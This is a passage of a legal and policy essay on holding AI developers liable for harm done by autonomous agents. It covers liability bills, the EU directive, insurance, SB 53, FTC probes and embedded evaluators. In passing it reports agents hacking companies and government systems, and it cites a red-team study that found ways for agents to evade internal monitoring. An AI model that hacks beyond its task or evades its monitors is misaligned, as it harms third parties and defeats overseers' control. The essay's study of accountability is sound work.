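The legal basis for strict liability also affects discovery. If Calder asks a judge to class the developer's work as abnormally dangerous, she has to show that a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care, and the developer's tests are good evidence of that. If a statute makes developers strictly liable, she doesn't have to show this. She would therefore be compensated more reliably under a statute, but she would have less reason to see the developer's files.

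Under product liability, Calder would have to prove a defect, which usually means examining the design and the tests. A dispute over causation can also lead to discovery. If the developer denies that its agent was involved, she can ask for its logs, and perhaps for records of similar break-ins. If the logs would be embarrassing, the developer has another reason to admit what happened.

Governments can also impose penalties that depend on fault. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP was strictly liable for cleanup and damages, but the federal penalty was up to $1,100 a barrel, or up to $4,300 if the company had been grossly negligent. For the 3.19 million barrels the court eventually counted, a finding of gross negligence raised the maximum from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP therefore had good reason to fight over its safety decisions at trial, where much of the evidence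 came out. A similar rule could benefit victims of AI agents, but officials would have to be willing to bring the case.

The most direct remedy is a duty to disclose that applies regardless of what the plaintiff has to prove. A statute could require any developer that compensates victims of a break-in by its AI agent to publish a short account of what happened, what it had found in testing and what it changed, omitting instructions that would help criminals. This would cost little compared with years of discovery, though a company writing about its own mistakes would be less thorough than a hostile lawyer. The requirement would work better if the company had to swear to the account and victims could challenge it.

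Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. The request should make the documents less likely to be lost or destroyed if Hugging Face never sues, though it does not make them public.

### Four laws and proposals

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. If he is right, third parties would need a new statute to sue under strict liability. Members of Congress have made three relevant proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026, while the European Union has gone further.

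Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, meaning she was inviting comments before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, it would also hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Of the three American proposals, this one would help Calder most, but it also creates the greatest risk that a developer will admit liability and keep its files closed. Trahan could reduce that risk by adding a duty to disclose or by allowing punitive damages for recklessness.

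Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it a day later as a plan. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) instead describes liability for "reckless design", which would be harder to prove.

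Under either standard, what the developer knew and did would be central to the case, so victims could demand its safety files. The bill could also help Hugging Face recover the cost of its investigation, because the existing act already counts such costs as losses. But Congress would have to deal with the sentence that bars claims over negligent software design, or developers would use it as a defense. Calder would benefit less, because she would still have to prove something close to negligence.

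At a Senate hearing Hawley held on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested combining the two approaches. LaCasse reports that he would let consumers sue under the hacking law over an agent's cyberattack, and would impose strict liability when such an attack caused serious physical injury or death. Neither Hugging Face nor Calder would qualify under the strict liability rule.

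Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. According to Bexis (2025), a contributor to a blog on product liability defense, the bill provides four grounds for liability: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

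Even a strict liability claim requires a defect, so the developer's design records would usually stay relevant. The bill might also cover models that have not gone on sale, because its definition of a developer includes a company that makes a system for its own commercial use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Hugging Face could argue that this definition covers agents in an internal test, which ordinary product liability might not cover.

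The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so which rules apply could depend on when a model was released or later substantially changed.

Article 9 of the directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which most European plaintiffs have been unable to do. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect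 or link is likely.

The directive comes closest to combining easier claims with access to evidence, but Calder and Hugging Face could not use it because only individuals, not companies, can claim, and it does not cover property used exclusively for business. It would cover a family in Lyon that lost all the photographs on its computer when an agent infected it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have helped both businesses and individuals obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based suits.

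Under the directive, a manufacturer can also keep some secrecy if its files are damaging enough that it would rather withhold them, accept the presumption of a defect and pay damages. Most European countries don't award punitive damages, so this may cost the company little unless national law adds a further penalty. When a company does comply, the evidence goes to the claimant and the court, not to the public.

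| Law or proposal | Must the victim prove carelessness? | Are safety files likely to matter? | Could Calder use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | No | Less, unless Congress adds a reason to see them | Probably |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Yes, or recklessness | Yes | Probably |
| AI LEAD Act | On two of the four routes | Yes, to prove a defect or breach | Perhaps |
| EU directive | No | Yes, with court-ordered disclosure | No |

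The current U.S. Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### When the developer cannot pay

Kahn reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, had filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing generally stops lawsuits against the company immediately. People with unpaid claims join the other creditors, though they can usually keep suing co-defendants, which could matter to anyone who sued Google along with Character.AI.

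Victims are often among the last creditors paid in a bankruptcy. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $50 million in assets and owes $30 million to lenders who hold those assets as security, which leaves $20 million for everyone else. If 40 injured people are owed $5 million each and suppliers are owed another $50 million, the company has $250 million of other debts and can pay eight cents on the dollar, so each victim gets $400,000. Strict liability would not increase the $20 million. If it allowed another 40 people to prove claims of $5 million each, each victim would get about $222,000.

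Bankruptcy sometimes gives creditors access to a company's files. Under Bankruptcy Rule 2004, a creditor can ask the court for permission to examine the company about its conduct, property and debts without first proving a claim. Judges often refuse when the creditor is using the rule to get around discovery in a separate lawsuit. The company must also list its assets and debts publicly, but those lists don't explain why a chatbot encouraged a child to kill himself.

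Under the AI LEAD Act, victims may still have a deployer to sue if the developer is bankrupt. A deployer, meaning a business that uses someone else's AI system, could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Having a second defendant would help only if the deployer is itself liable under the bill, for example because it modified or misused the system.

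Compulsory insurance, which Weil favors, would do more for outsiders. If the law required every developer of AI agents to carry $100 million of coverage, Calder could collect her $1.8 million even if the developer were a bankrupt startup. Setting the amount is hard. Enough coverage for a catastrophe might be impossible to buy, as Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry's capacity suggests, while a low minimum would let victims of large attacks recover little more than they can now.

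Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry $500 million of insurance for its site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has some reason to care how carefully the others behave. But reactors are all licensed and easy to count, whereas a company can train or modify an AI model without a license, and the few frontier developers would make a small pool. Price-Anderson also limits the industry's total liability, so AI companies might want a similar limit in return for joining a pool.

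Insurance works well with strict liability because an insurer can estimate how often an agent causes harm more easily than how often a jury will find its developer careless. Insurance has a mixed effect on discovery. When setting its price, an insurer could demand test results before release, which no plaintiff's lawyer can do. After an accident, however, the insurer would often control the defense and would have strong reason to settle a clear claim quickly. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, which are Calder's best reason to see the files. Even a fully insured developer would therefore have some of its own money at stake, and Calder would have something to bargain with if the developer refused to explain what its agent had done.

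## How far agencies and legislatures have held AI developers to account

Defenders of tort suits usually assume that agencies and legislatures are too slow, too poorly informed or too close to industry to police powerful companies on their own. The events of 2025 and 2026 support the point about information, because American officials mostly learned of AI incidents when a company chose to tell them. But once they knew, some acted within days, long before a plaintiff's lawyer could have reached discovery.

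### How officials heard about rogue agents

OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a Medicare portal, and then emailed an inbox meant for the general public. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) cite both delays as signs of a gap in the law.

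No federal law generally requires a developer to report dangerous behavior by its models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Public companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data is exposed. If an agent wrecked Calder's freezers without exposing such data, its developer might not have to tell anyone.

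GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, found that none of the recent incidents had become public through the reporting laws already in force. The public had learned of them only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, hacked businesses and government evaluators.

### The White House disclosure order

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department about its agent's 20 visa applications, one from May and the rest from August. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created in late September, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super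 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the task force's launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The task force called disclosure "not optional", but its statement does not cite a statute, specify a penalty or define an incident. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

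Even a strict order would not have revealed the first visa application in May, because Anthropic did not discover the problem until late September. A developer can report only what it has noticed, so the government would also need to make companies keep good logs and search them. The public also depends on the company's account. Anthropic published one the day after it told the State Department, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

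In mid-November the task force softened its approach, advising federal agencies to limit penalties for the next 12 months for companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. GovAI also recommends trying some protection for companies that report early and candidly, so the advice may not be just a concession to industry. American aviation regulators have long waived penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations. The task force's advice concerns penalties from agencies, so it would not stop Calder from suing.

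### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that it can use before suing. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

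Calder's lawyer would want much the same material. The FTC could ask for it about three months after the Hugging Face hack, without first having to defeat a motion to dismiss. The families who sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April were still arguing over such motions in December.

But the public has seen none of these documents. Federal law generally keeps them confidential, even from freedom-of-information requests, though the FTC can use them if it sues. Because the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, it could readily pursue a developer that lied to customers about safety, but would have a harder time pursuing one that told the truth and then damaged a stranger's freezers.

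The FTC was slower to respond to chatbots. In September 2025, 11 months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, it ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions.

### Nine states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own courts. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

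The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states prepared their complaints with the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in them. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

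The states' complaints are public, but their claims about agents rely on what OpenAI had already admitted about Hugging Face. The states also sued later than private plaintiffs, with Florida filing ten months after the Raines. Discovery could eventually make the states' cases much more valuable, as it did Minnesota's case against the tobacco companies.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California has the most developed reporting law of any state, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It addresses the worry that officials know too little. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and colleagues, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, which gives the state a way to check their claims.

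Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to PolicyRisk, they can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

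Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- death or bodily injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
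- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Calder's loss of $1.8 million would probably not qualify. Even if the same agent did equal damage to 500 businesses at once, the $900 million total would still be below the threshold. State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported either (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

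The public would not see an incident report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

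Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, and the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the hack.

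| Measure | Information officials can get | Timing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Companies' accounts of incidents | "Immediately", once a company notices | Mostly what the company publishes |
| FTC investigation | Internal documents and testimony | Demands about three months after the Hugging Face hack | Nothing so far |
| State suits against OpenAI | Internal records, if the cases reach discovery | Probably months or years | Complaints now, perhaps records later |
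| SB 53 | Risk summaries and reports of the gravest incidents | 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Safety plans, but not incident reports |

### Congress and the attempts to block state laws

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The CLAIM Act and the other liability bills have not passed either.

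Some politicians have also tried to stop the states from acting. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute that would do so.

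Such a statute could also end many injury suits, because tort law is mostly state law. If federal law preempted Calder's claim, the judge would dismiss it before discovery. She would get neither compensation nor access to the developer's files unless Congress gave her a federal right to sue.

The outcome would depend heavily on the statute's wording. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court held that the state "requirements" the statute displaced included tort duties. A similarly worded AI statute could defeat Calder's claim that the developer should have tested its agent more thoroughly than federal rules required. She might still be able to sue if the developer had broken the federal rules.

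In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), by contrast, a federal boating statute displaced any state "law or regulation" but expressly preserved common-law liability. The Court unanimously let a man sue over the design of the boat engine that had killed his wife. Calder would be much safer under a statute like that, but not entirely safe. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag, despite a similar clause, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. A federal rule that let AI developers choose among several safeguards might block suits in the same way.

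In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Lawyers could argue about whether damages count as a penalty. If they do, the victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting would be more likely than Calder to lose their claims, because the user in her case told the agent only to make money.

### Whether industry has captured the regulators

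California offers the clearest evidence of industry influence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which much of the industry opposed and which was stronger than the later safety bill, SB 53. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies and dropped provisions on liability. Late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might have less protection.

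The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's frontier AI law.

People also move between the companies and the institutions that advise on regulating them. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California study that first proposed the approach behind SB 53, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who proposed replacing some tort claims with private oversight, is at OpenAI. A third contributor, Michael Chen, went to the California office that receives incident reports. Capture theory predicts such moves, but they don't show that anyone's advice was biased, since few people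 understand both AI and policy.

Other evidence suggests that capture has been far from complete. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws almost unanimously, and three states passed frontier AI laws. New York's became law even though Leading the Future had targeted its sponsor. The companies also disagree with each other, although the simplest version of capture theory treats an industry as having one interest. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival political group that supports AI regulation.

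OpenAI's behavior fits either view. It had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face hack it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That would probably cover another hack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that destroyed a third party's equipment without reaching any confidential data.

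In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. The results therefore show that industry money could not guarantee friendly legislators, but they are weaker evidence that voters punished candidates for taking it.

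The industry seems to have been better at weakening laws than at preventing them. This somewhat supports the argument for tort suits, although a legislature willing to drop liability provisions from a safety bill might also limit tort claims.

Politicians can also undermine an agency's independence. PBS News reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) that staff at the federal center that tests AI models were asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force. Anthropic has warned investors that it may face disproportionate government scrutiny. An administration could use an investigation to punish a company it disliked or drop one against a company it favored, but it could not drop Calder's suit.

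### What an agency could do before anyone is hurt

A well-designed agency would still have powers that a court lacks. Like Ball's private auditors, it could employ people who know how to test models, and it could inspect a developer's safeguards before anyone was hurt. It could also set one rule for every developer, whereas nine state courts are now considering similar accusations about ChatGPT and could each reach a different answer.

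American agencies have only some of these powers. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing center examine models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. No federal agency has a general power to make a developer delay a release until the model passes an examination. California's SB 53 requires safety plans but does not give the state that power either. For now, agencies often cannot compel developers to act, and lawsuits usually come too late.

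Better reporting laws would fix part of this. GovAI wants them to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, and to require developers to preserve specified data and have outsiders investigate serious cases. Under such a law, a developer would have to report an agent that reached Calder's network but stopped before damaging anything. Tort law can do almost nothing about a near miss because nobody has suffered a loss.

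### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already see more of the developers' safety work than most regulators or plaintiffs do. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

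This access has already produced useful information. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and published its findings in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, then spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that when the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since begun monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

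None of the injury suits has publicly revealed anything as specific about a developer's safety systems. A plaintiff could also use such a report to get past a motion to dismiss.

The developers decide how much the evaluators can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism, although METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring was critical.

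Anthropic compares the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they can use legal powers if it refuses to cooperate. METR has no such powers and cannot make an executive testify under oath about who ignored a warning. It can, however, tell the public much more than a bank examiner can, because American law keeps examiners' reports confidential. A law that gave evaluators a right of access, and let developers remove only trade secrets, private data and dangerous instructions from published reports, would combine the bank examiners' legal access with METR's greater openness.
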